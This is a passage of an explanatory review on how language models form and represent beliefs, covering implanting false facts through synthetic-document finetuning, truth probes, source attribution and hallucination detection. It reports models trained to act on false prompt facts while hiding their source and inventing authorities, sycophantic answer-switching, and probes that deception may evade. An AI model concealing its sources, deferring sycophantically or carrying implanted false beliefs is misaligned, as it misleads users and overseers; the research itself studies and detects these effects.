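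Longer reasoning hardly helped. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They instructed it to question its knowledge and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In the cake example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still chose 450°F. Across the facts tested, the model switched between the true and false versions partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. With plausible facts, it usually switched from the true version to the false one.

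These were open models from 2024 and 2025, and Slocum and colleagues point out that training had probably never rewarded them for questioning their own beliefs. Later models might do better. Size alone didn't help, since larger models held the false facts at least as firmly as smaller ones in families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

### Credible names and plain warnings

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the apparent authority of the documents mattered, as it should have if the models weighed their sources. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third included no names or affiliations. The models adopted the false facts about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause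 is unclear.

Slocum and colleagues opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. One version also listed the false claims, and another described the document as "a fake document from Makebelievistan". These warnings weakened belief in egregious false claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, a model easily identified it as false, so it either did not use this ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway.

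Only an instruction to pretend prevented the models from adopting the false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began by labelling the claims as false and telling it to act as if they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. A network can evidently keep some claims separate from what it treats as true, but labelling the document was not enough to make it do this.

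These results don't necessarily contradict the tag experiment, where the effect was small even though the model had 2,000 examples from which to learn what the tags meant. Here, thousands of documents repeated the same claim, so a slight discount on each might not visibly change their combined effect.

The number and variety of documents mattered more than their apparent authority. The models typically began to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. With the total fixed at 40,000, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but varied documents made the models much more likely to use the claim in other tasks. The varied documents also all came from that one description, so they amounted to a single source.

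Slocum and colleagues also asked models to identify the false information they had recently been trained on. Before the researchers made the implanted facts less prominent, the models sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when asked for recently learned true information. Training had made the subject prominent without marking it as false. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) instead compared activations before and after this kind of training. Even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, the difference revealed what the training documents had been about. An AI investigator given these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than one that could only question the model.

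### Coherence with other claims

Slocum and colleagues then examined how the models represented the implanted claims, first using truth probes, which are classifiers trained to separate true from false statements by a model's activations. Probes trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false, except when the claim was egregiously false.

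In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and collected 20 more facts they did not implant. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 facts and tested them on the one left out. Because the model had also learned some of the true facts from synthetic documents, a probe could not succeed just by detecting that kind of training. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. No simple direction in the activations separated the facts they missed from genuine knowledge.

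A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes relied on words of surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

Egregiously false facts remained fragile. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question was a good predictor of success, and accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests.

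This resistance gives a model some protection against falsehood, but it depends on how well a claim fits everything else the model has learned. No step in training tests the temperature by baking a cake. If most of the pretraining corpus had given 450°F, documents with the correct temperature would have met the same resistance. The effect can also favour a falsehood, as it did with some of the news items. Slocum and colleagues chose real events that happened after the training data ended and tended to be surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The false versions, in which the events never happened, were therefore more plausible to the model even before any fine-tuning.

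### Telling the prompt from the weights

Models pay more attention to sources that appear in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when documents in a prompt disagree, models consistently favour sources with a more credible reputation, even when they can abstain. However, the preferences they state differ considerably from those they act on. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) summarises research in which models adjust their trust in other participants based on the history of their interactions.

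The reputations still come from training data. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studied how models that process both images and text treat eight news outlets, and found a correlation with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news sources. The paper interprets this as agreement with one contested professional standard, not as proof that the models know which outlets are accurate.

A network's activations also show whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built examples in which only one of the two could supply the answer. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could recall a particular name without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage; otherwise, they left it in. Each prompt ended with an unfinished sentence for the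 model to complete with the name.

This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Probes trained on the models' activations scored up to 0.96 at identifying the source, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.66, so wording alone explained a small part of the probes' accuracy. Without further training, a probe also classified 92% to 99% of answers correctly on two other sets of questions.

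Brink and colleagues then checked whether the probe was only detecting whether a passage was present. They paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights. But when they placed the correct answer in a passage about something else, the probe's score fell to 0.72. When both the passage and the weights contained the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage.

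Knowing whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights is useful to a company whose chatbot should answer only from official policy. Relying on a misleading passage when the answer was in the weights raised the risk of error by up to about 70%, and relying on the weights when the answer was in the passage raised it by about 30%. Many errors remained even when the model used the right source. A probe might correctly show that the 450°F in an answer came from a recipe in the prompt, but the recipe could be wrong. If the figure came from the weights, the probe would not show which training documents it came from.

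Training can also remove the distinction from a model's answers. Sutradhar and Roger (*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, November 2026) placed false facts in a marked section of the prompt for Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. They then fine-tuned the model on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the marked section before each document, and tested it on facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the original model acted on a false fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

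The trained model sometimes invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. Its internal processing also changed. Sutradhar and Roger translated activations into the words those activations make the model more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but the trained model processed it much like a true one.

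The model gave up the new beliefs more easily than those implanted by training on a single fact, especially when a user twice insisted that authoritative sources contradicted them. It also cited the prompt more often for events after its training data ended, perhaps because it had no earlier knowledge to attribute them to. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This reduced the citations further, but they warn that the reward may have taught the model to hide its source without changing how much it believed the fact.

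### How people remember sources

People lose track of sources too. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for working out where a memory came from, such as whether one saw an event or only heard about it. In a 1951 experiment, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first, but four weeks later the difference had largely disappeared. Herbert Kelman and Hovland later found that reminding people of the source restored the difference. The participants still had the information about the source but had stopped connecting it with the claim.

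Repetition can also make a claim seem true to people, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977 that students rated plausible statements as truer if they had encountered them in earlier sessions. Later experiments found the effect even for statements that contradicted what the participants knew. This closely resembles what happens in a model trained on 40,000 documents, although people may need to encounter a statement only once or twice for the effect to appear.

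People can often recall how they learned something. A cook may remember reading 350°F in a particular book, or burning a cake at a higher temperature. These memories are fallible, but they let the cook reconsider a belief if the book turns out to be full of mistakes, and give more weight to the burnt cake than to the book. A language model can also name a cookbook when asked where it learned the temperature, but without a search tool or a document in the prompt, it produces the title the same way it produces the temperature, from associations in its weights.

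## Internal signals that separate true statements from false ones

A network might carry information about whether a claim is true even if its source cannot be identified. Researchers can look for this information in a model's activations with truth probes, the classifiers that Slocum and colleagues applied to implanted facts. These probes work well on many kinds of statement, but researchers disagree about what they detect, because true statements usually have other properties too, such as being common claims or fitting with other claims.

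### How a truth probe works

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built probes for four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers. One of their datasets contained 1,594 statements about cities. Half were true, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and half were false. The procedure has four steps.

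1. Run every statement through the model and record the activations at the final full stop in one layer. By that token, attention can have brought in information from the whole statement.
2. Set some of the statements aside for testing, in this case 478.
3. Use the others to find a truth direction, meaning a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.
4. Score each test statement by how far its activations lie along that direction.

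The simplest way to find the direction is to take a difference of means. If μ_T is the average of the activations for the true training statements and μ_F is the average for the false ones, the truth direction is

θ = μ_T − μ_F.

A new statement with activations h gets the score

s = θ · (h − μ),

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The probe classifies the statement as true if the score is positive. Suppose that a model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 5) for true statements and (1, 5) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and μ is (2, 5). A statement with activations (2.5, 9) scores 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 4 = 1, so the probe classifies it as true. The second number, which might depend on the topic, has no effect.

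Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression, which adjusts a direction step by step until it separates the training statements as well as possible. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

A probe needs to be tested on new statements because, with 4,096 numbers for each of 1,116 training statements, some direction would separate almost any arbitrary split of them into two groups. Success on new statements about the same topic is better evidence than success on the training statements, and success on a different topic is better still.

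Researchers reported the first internal signals that separate true statements from false ones between 2022 and 2024. Collin Burns and colleagues found one without truth labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify labeled activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then presented evidence that a single direction in the activations was enough to separate true from false statements, and that a direction found on one topic also worked on others.

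### Negated statements

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, the philosophers who proposed conditions for attributing beliefs to models, found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated statements. A probe trained on "Paris is in France" could not be relied on for "Paris is not in Australia". Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) takes as its starting point. They modelled the activations for a statement as

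a = μ + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P,

where μ is now the average for statements of that type, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true from false whatever the wording. The product τ · p is +1 both for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France", so the polarity direction, t_P, indicates whether the city and the country belong together, not whether the statement is true.

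In affirmative statements the two signals always agree, so a probe trained only on those learns their sum, t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ along t_G − t_P. The gap between their scores is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, this number is negative, and the probe ranks the negated statements backwards.

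Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 1 on new affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. Their shares were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. By the middle layers, t_G dominated, and the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

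In the early layers, the probe mostly detects the learned association between Paris and France. The activations reflect how the word "not" changes the statement only in later layers. A probe can score almost perfectly on affirmative statements by detecting only association, so a high score in one layer on one type of sentence is weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements largely solves the problem. *Social Priors* (2026) estimated t_G from statements about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. This direction had an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and within negated ones. On 200 other statements, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 in each of 15 models. Despite these scores, the probe typically identified only half of one class when the error rate on the other was held to 1%.

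### How text alone can produce the signal

The pretraining loss has no term for truth, so a truth signal needs an explanation. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements in natural text tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones (the truth co-occurrence hypothesis). For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A network that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second.

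They tested the idea on artificial training texts of four tokens each: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise both are random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". Recognizing whether the first attribute is correct therefore helps the network predict the fourth token.

Suppose there are N possible attributes, where N is large, and the network has memorised the capitals. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do after "Japan" is to give Tokyo a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all N attributes. If it compares the first pair with its memory, it can work out which kind of text it has received. After a correct pair it can give Tokyo a probability of 1, which saves −log ρ. After an incorrect pair it can give every attribute a probability of 1/N instead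 of (1 − ρ)/N, which saves −log(1 − ρ). The average saving is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

the binary entropy of ρ. With natural logarithms it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when half the texts are true, falls to 0.06 when 99% are true, and is zero when all of them are. Training can therefore reward a network for keeping track of truth, but only if some of the text is false.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a network with a single attention layer can make the comparison. In a simplified version, attention adds up four vectors. Writing each vector as the word it stands for, the sum after "France Paris" is

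−α₁ · France + α₂ · France + β₁ · Paris − β₂ · Paris,

where all the coefficients are positive. The α₂ term stands for the country that the second token belongs to, and the β₁ term for the capital that the network has stored for the first. After a correct pair, the terms partly cancel and leave a short vector. After "France Lima", the α₂ term becomes Peru and the β₂ term becomes Lima, so nothing cancels and the vector is longer. The network then rescales all vectors to the same length. This amplifies whatever else the shorter vector contains, including the prediction of Tokyo, and makes the network more confident after a correct pair. The rescaling also allows a straight line to separate correct pairs from incorrect ones. The truth signal in this network is thus a comparison between the attribute in the text and the attribute in memory.

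A complete network trained on 512 subjects with ρ at 0.99 learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the pairs, and it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even after an incorrect first pair. The truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or about a million examples, and at roughly the same time the network became less confident after incorrect pairs. The signal appeared later with ρ at 0.999, and did not appear when all the texts were true. Small transformers of two to nine layers showed the same two phases when they learned from ordinary sentences about one kind of fact, such as where people work.

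In this experiment, "true" means the attribute that occurs most often with a subject in the training data. If 99% of the texts had paired France with Lima, the network would have stored Lima, and the same mechanism would have marked "France Paris" as false. This account fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that probes usually classified a false claim as true after thousands of documents had repeated it. The experiment's artificial world also leaves out claims that most texts get wrong and a few careful texts get right, for which the difference between verified and merely common matters most.

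Evidence that the hypothesis holds for natural text is limited. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had judged from the text whether each event had certainly happened or certainly not happened, and they put 2.1% in the "not happened" group. If these events had been scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same article were both in that group would have been 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.00090, about twice as high, and the rate varied between articles 23% more than expected by chance. The researchers take this as a sign that false assertions cluster. But an accurate report that a planned strike did not take place also contains an event that did not happen, so the clustering of such events in some articles does not establish that false statements cluster.

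Ravfogel and colleagues tested a real model more directly by having Llama 3 8B complete factual sentences about which languages people speak. When two false sentences came first, the probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower than when two true sentences came first. They then calculated μ_T − μ_F in one layer and added three times this vector to the activations, which tended to raise the probability of the right answer even after false sentences. The model's predictions therefore depended on the truth of the preceding text, as the hypothesis implies. They describe their mechanism as one possible route to a truth signal and think there are probably others. Style is an obvious candidate, since encyclopaedias and casual posts differ in wording as well as accuracy.

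### One signal for several kinds of truth

Comparing a statement with memory should work on any subject, as long as the training text settles whether the statement is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth.

| Kind | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
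| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

In the ethical set, the probe had to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. That set had 4,000 examples and the other four had about 1,200 each. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the examples. Ying and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, training a probe on one kind of example at a time and testing it on all five. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and also worked well on the other four.

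A probe trained only on facts about the world could therefore also tell which statements about *The Lord of the Rings* match the book. No measurement could confirm that Frodo carried the Ring, because the only evidence is text. For statements about the novel, the part of the signal that fact and fiction share tracks what the text supports. That part cannot depend on a connection between the model and the thing described, and it does not mark claims that someone has checked against the world.

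A person who has read the book would also call the sentence about Frodo true, taking "in the story" for granted, so this doesn't mean that the model confuses fiction with fact. Distinguishing fictional statements from factual ones would require a different probe, trained for that task. Despite the shared signal, the original probe can still be useful for empirical claims, because much of what texts agree on comes from measurements, but it doesn't check those claims independently.

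### Where transfer fails

The same probes, trained on the five kinds of truth, did poorly when a model changed its answer to please a user, with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then repeated each question with an invented biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its response as a sycophantic lie. For comparison, they used cases with the same biography and question in which the model kept its original answer.

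A probe trained on these examples did detect them, so the model's activations differ when it gives in. But it's debatable whether the model was lying. Someone who defers to a person with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed their mind, and a probe for sincere belief should not flag that as a lie. The experiment treats the model's first answer as its real belief, which is a strong assumption given how easily Sokol and colleagues talked models out of correct claims.

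Part of the failure seems to come from post-training. In base models, probes trained on the four kinds other than ethical truth reached 0.74 on the sycophancy test. In the post-trained versions of the 70B and 8B models, they reached 0.62 and 0.59. But 0.74 is still low, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

In another test, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted a true statement as the lie because it went against the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth should have ranked these examples backwards and scored near 0, while one that tracked obedience to the instruction should have scored near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

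Ying and colleagues think models have a general truth signal despite failures like these, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence against one. Their evidence is that a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. To look for more signals, they found the direction that best separated true from false across all the datasets, removed it from the activations and searched again. The first five directions each worked across the datasets, the best of them with accuracies between 85% and 100%. After removing these, they found directions that worked only for definitional, empirical and fictional statements, and others that worked for only one kind. This suggests that a model has many truth directions, some general and some narrow, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them.

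How well a probe transfers to new data depends on the angle between its direction and the direction that suits those data. Ordinary angles are misleading because the activations vary strongly in fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still classify statements in much the same way. When Ying and colleagues gave more weight to the dimensions in which the activations varied more, the angles accounted for 98% of the differences in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary angles.

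A direction that works across known datasets may not work on a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that new forms of deception may evade even probes trained on many kinds of data. Their joint probe succeeded on sycophancy after training on examples of it, so the result doesn't show that researchers could have found the right direction without such examples.

### Claims that take working out

A network can't compare some claims with memory because no text contains them. Few people have written down whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, but anyone can check it with a little arithmetic. If the truth signal reflected that kind of check, it should appear for such claims too.

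Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps needed to assess a statement. Some statements required counting how many of five listed cities were in a given country, and others contained one, two or three arithmetic operations. Good truth directions appeared in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but they appeared later and were weaker for counting and arithmetic. A probe trained on statements about two cities, which a model can assess without really counting, scored 0.57 on the five-city statements, while one trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic.

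The models in this experiment had between 2 and 9 billion weights and processed each statement without writing out steps. Larger models, or models that write out the calculation first, might show a clearer signal. Longer statements were also harder, so length may explain part of the decline. Still, the signal was strongest for statements that needed only recall and faded when the model had to compute and keep intermediate results.

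Asking the model to assess a statement also changed the signal. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the best truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Asking for an assessment also helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple factual statements without an instruction to assess them and 1.0 with one. The model evidently processes a statement differently when it has to judge it, so a probe trained on plain statements may miss part of what the model can work out.

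The signal also depends on what a model has learned. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* compared a probe that uses a single direction with one that can use all the linear information in the activations. In the small models it examined, the gap between the two probes grew with the share of facts the model could not produce.

### Ruling out other explanations

The wording of statements in a dataset can reveal which ones are true. For example, a sentence that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is usually true, so a classifier could learn to label it true from those words alone, without any knowledge of arithmetic or access to a model's activations.

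Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such patterns go in the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used. He trained classifiers on short sequences of letters and words from the statements, and called their accuracy the floor. A probe's score then becomes

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best possible accuracy, here set to 1. U is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the probe achieves.

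The wording-only baseline was close to 50%, which is chance, for most of the datasets, but 97% to 99% for the number comparisons, so a good score on those shows little about truth. The wording clue is reversed for "smaller than", and Garg's wording classifier, trained on "larger than", got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Marks and Tegmark's own probe scored only 7% on this transfer in Llama 2 13B and 55% in the 70B version, so it may have relied on the same clue.

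Probes transferred much better between unrelated topics. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on both sets of number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it classified 97% of them correctly. The floor for this transfer was 49%, which gives a U of (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94. Their probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities classified 96% to 99% of negated translations correctly, against a floor of 50%. Wording patterns of the kind Garg measured cannot explain these results. A better classifier might raise the floor, but only if the phrasing of number comparisons contains some clue that also reveals whether a translation is correct.

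A probe trained to detect truth may also learn to detect the answer the model's instructions call for instead. The two have identical labels if every training example comes from a model following an instruction to answer truthfully. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained on such examples can fail when the two differ, even though a different linear probe could still recover the truth from the same activations.

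Truth is harder to separate from plausibility. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model believes it. One of its results counts against the simplest version of this concern. A probe that separated falsehoods people believed in a particular era from falsehoods they did not believe had a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so these models do not treat having once been widely believed as the same property as being true. But modern text often identifies old errors as errors, so a signal that tracks the consensus of the training data would produce the same result. To separate truth from consensus, researchers would need claims that most of the training text gets wrong and that a measurement or proof has since settled.

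### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the rest of the network may not use it. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by adding truth directions to its activations and comparing the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer to 1,024 factual questions. Most of the narrow directions helped slightly, raising the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average. The general direction lowered the ratio by about 7%.

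These effects were small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. They were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of narrow ones that is useful to an observer but has no role of its own in producing answers. The questions were also all factual, while the general direction included differences related to sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy direction alone did even more harm. The larger effect in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment came from a direction fitted to one kind of fact, which is consistent with the narrow directions having most of the influence on answers.

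A model can also carry a clear truth signal and still answer wrongly. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, both with and without negation. Several base models still answered questions about the negated statements poorly, and post-training corrected them. To locate the correction, Laubrock swapped activations between the base and post-trained versions of four models. From the middle layers onwards, the correction was in the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model.

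Post-training can also make a model's answers worse while its activations still carry the information needed to answer correctly. When Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes did well but the models' answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers less accurate. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved the answers for newspapers and textbooks but reversed them for chat messages.

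Most of these experiments use clearly true or clearly false statements that researchers or other models wrote. Servedio (2025) objects that such datasets are unrealistic and that results from them may not carry over to text a model writes itself. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, studied models' own answers and also found information about truthfulness in the activations, but their probes transferred only between tasks that required similar skills.

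## Whether a model can tell its knowledge from its guesses

A probe that reads a model's activations while the model answers a question could warn the user that the answer is a guess. But some wrong answers come from a strong link the model has learned between the subject and the wrong answer, rather than from ordinary guessing. The model produces these answers much as it would produce correct ones.

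### Wrong answers that come from recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated errors caused by learned associations from plain guesses. Many texts about Barack Obama mention Chicago, where he lived and worked for years. That association helps a model complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination. If a model is asked where Brenda Johnston was born and has learned nothing about her, it may answer "Portland" because the sentence needs a city. They call this an unassociated hallucination.

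Their example of a correct completion, that Obama studied in Chicago, is false. He went to college and law school in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The claim sounds plausible because Obama is strongly associated with Chicago.

For the experiment, they took facts about people from Wikidata, a free database, and turned them into 12,293 unfinished sentences about someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed each one. When an answer was wrong, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the person's name, so that later tokens could not draw on it, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If p is the original probability distribution over the next token and q is the distribution after blocking, the change is

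JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where m is the average of p and q, and KL measures how different two distributions are. The result is 0 if blocking the name makes no difference. With natural logarithms it reaches its maximum of 0.69 if the two distributions have no possible answer in common. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

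| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one wrong answer in six or seven was therefore associated. That share depends on the threshold, which is quite strict, since many correct answers must fall below their own average. It also depends on how well known the people are. Cheang and colleagues divided them into three groups by visits to their Wikipedia pages. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, or roughly one associated error for every four correct answers.

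Inside the network, the associated errors looked like correct recall. Cheang and colleagues disturbed each of the three parts of recall that Geva and colleagues had traced (the subject's vector, attention from the subject, and the last token's vector). This changed correct answers and associated errors strongly, but unassociated errors much less. The attention result was inevitable because they had used attention to sort the errors, but the other two results are independent evidence.

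They also compared the last token's vectors across different prompts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. By layer 25 of Llama, the average similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each vector now carried information about a particular person. Among unassociated errors it was still about 0.5, because those vectors mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared.

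### Detecting the two kinds of error

Cheang and colleagues then tried five signals that other researchers had proposed for detecting hallucinations. For each kind of error, they trained classifiers on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
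| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The scores for Mistral followed the same pattern. Every signal detected unassociated errors well, but none detected associated errors reliably. On associated errors, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject did no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, not whether the answer is true. Recall and truth usually coincide, which is why earlier detectors seemed to work.

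A score of 0.69 is above chance, so the activations carried some further information about correctness. The result doesn't show that the truth directions in the previous section detect only recall. Most false statements in those experiments paired a city with a country that has no particular link to it, but probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements had to do more than recognise familiar pairs. Those probes were also given complete statements, whereas a model preparing an answer hasn't yet produced the statement to be judged. The experiment does show that a fair test of a truth probe needs false statements whose terms are as strongly associated as those in the true ones.

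The same weakness appeared when Cheang and colleagues tried to teach Llama to decline questions. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those it would have answered with an unassociated error, but only 28% of those it would have answered with an associated one. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so when it recalled something, it refused about equally often whether its answer would have been right or wrong.

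Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for such errors to only 33%. Refusal training works when the answers to be refused share something the network can recognise, and these errors seem to share too little. The experiment tested two small models on short questions about people, without letting them reason before answering. A larger model might store the right birthplace more firmly, or work through the facts it has learned about a person's life and detect a conflict.

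### Signals from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a different account of what hallucination probes detect. They used 12 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and four sets of trivia and general knowledge questions. They probed the answers as well as the questions. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", for example, the key tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina", and the key token in the answer is "Columbia".

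They blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key tokens and checked whether the probe's verdict changed. If it did, they called the signal question-anchored, because the probe had depended on information passing from the question to the answer. If it didn't, they called the signal answer-anchored.

Two further tests supported the division. Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of a correctly answered question with the subject of another question, which should make a good detector report an error. This changed the probe's classification much more often for question-anchored cases than for the others. They also ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output then changed substantially for question-anchored cases and hardly at all for the others.

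Question-anchored cases tended to involve popular subjects and correct answers, while answer-anchored cases involved rarer subjects and more errors. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that the path from subject to answer matters most when the model has stored something about the subject. A classifier could also distinguish the two kinds of case from the model's activations, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 across three models and the four sets of questions.

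An answer-anchored signal cannot be a check that the answer fits the question, because the question is missing. The word "Columbia" alone is neither right nor wrong. But if the model adds that Columbia houses the South Carolina State House, the answer contains a claim that the network can compare with its memory. The signal might also come from how models word an answer when they have little to recall. Luo and colleagues showed that the answer contains this evidence, but not which of these forms it takes.

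Luo and colleagues used the distinction to improve detection by adjusting the answer's attention to the question according to which signal was present. In the two models they compared in most detail, the AUROC rose from 0.70–0.89 with an ordinary probe to 0.79–0.94 with this method. These scores combine all errors, so they don't show whether the method would catch the false belief that Obama was born in Chicago, which follows the same route from question to answer as a fact about him.

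### Confidence and repeated answers

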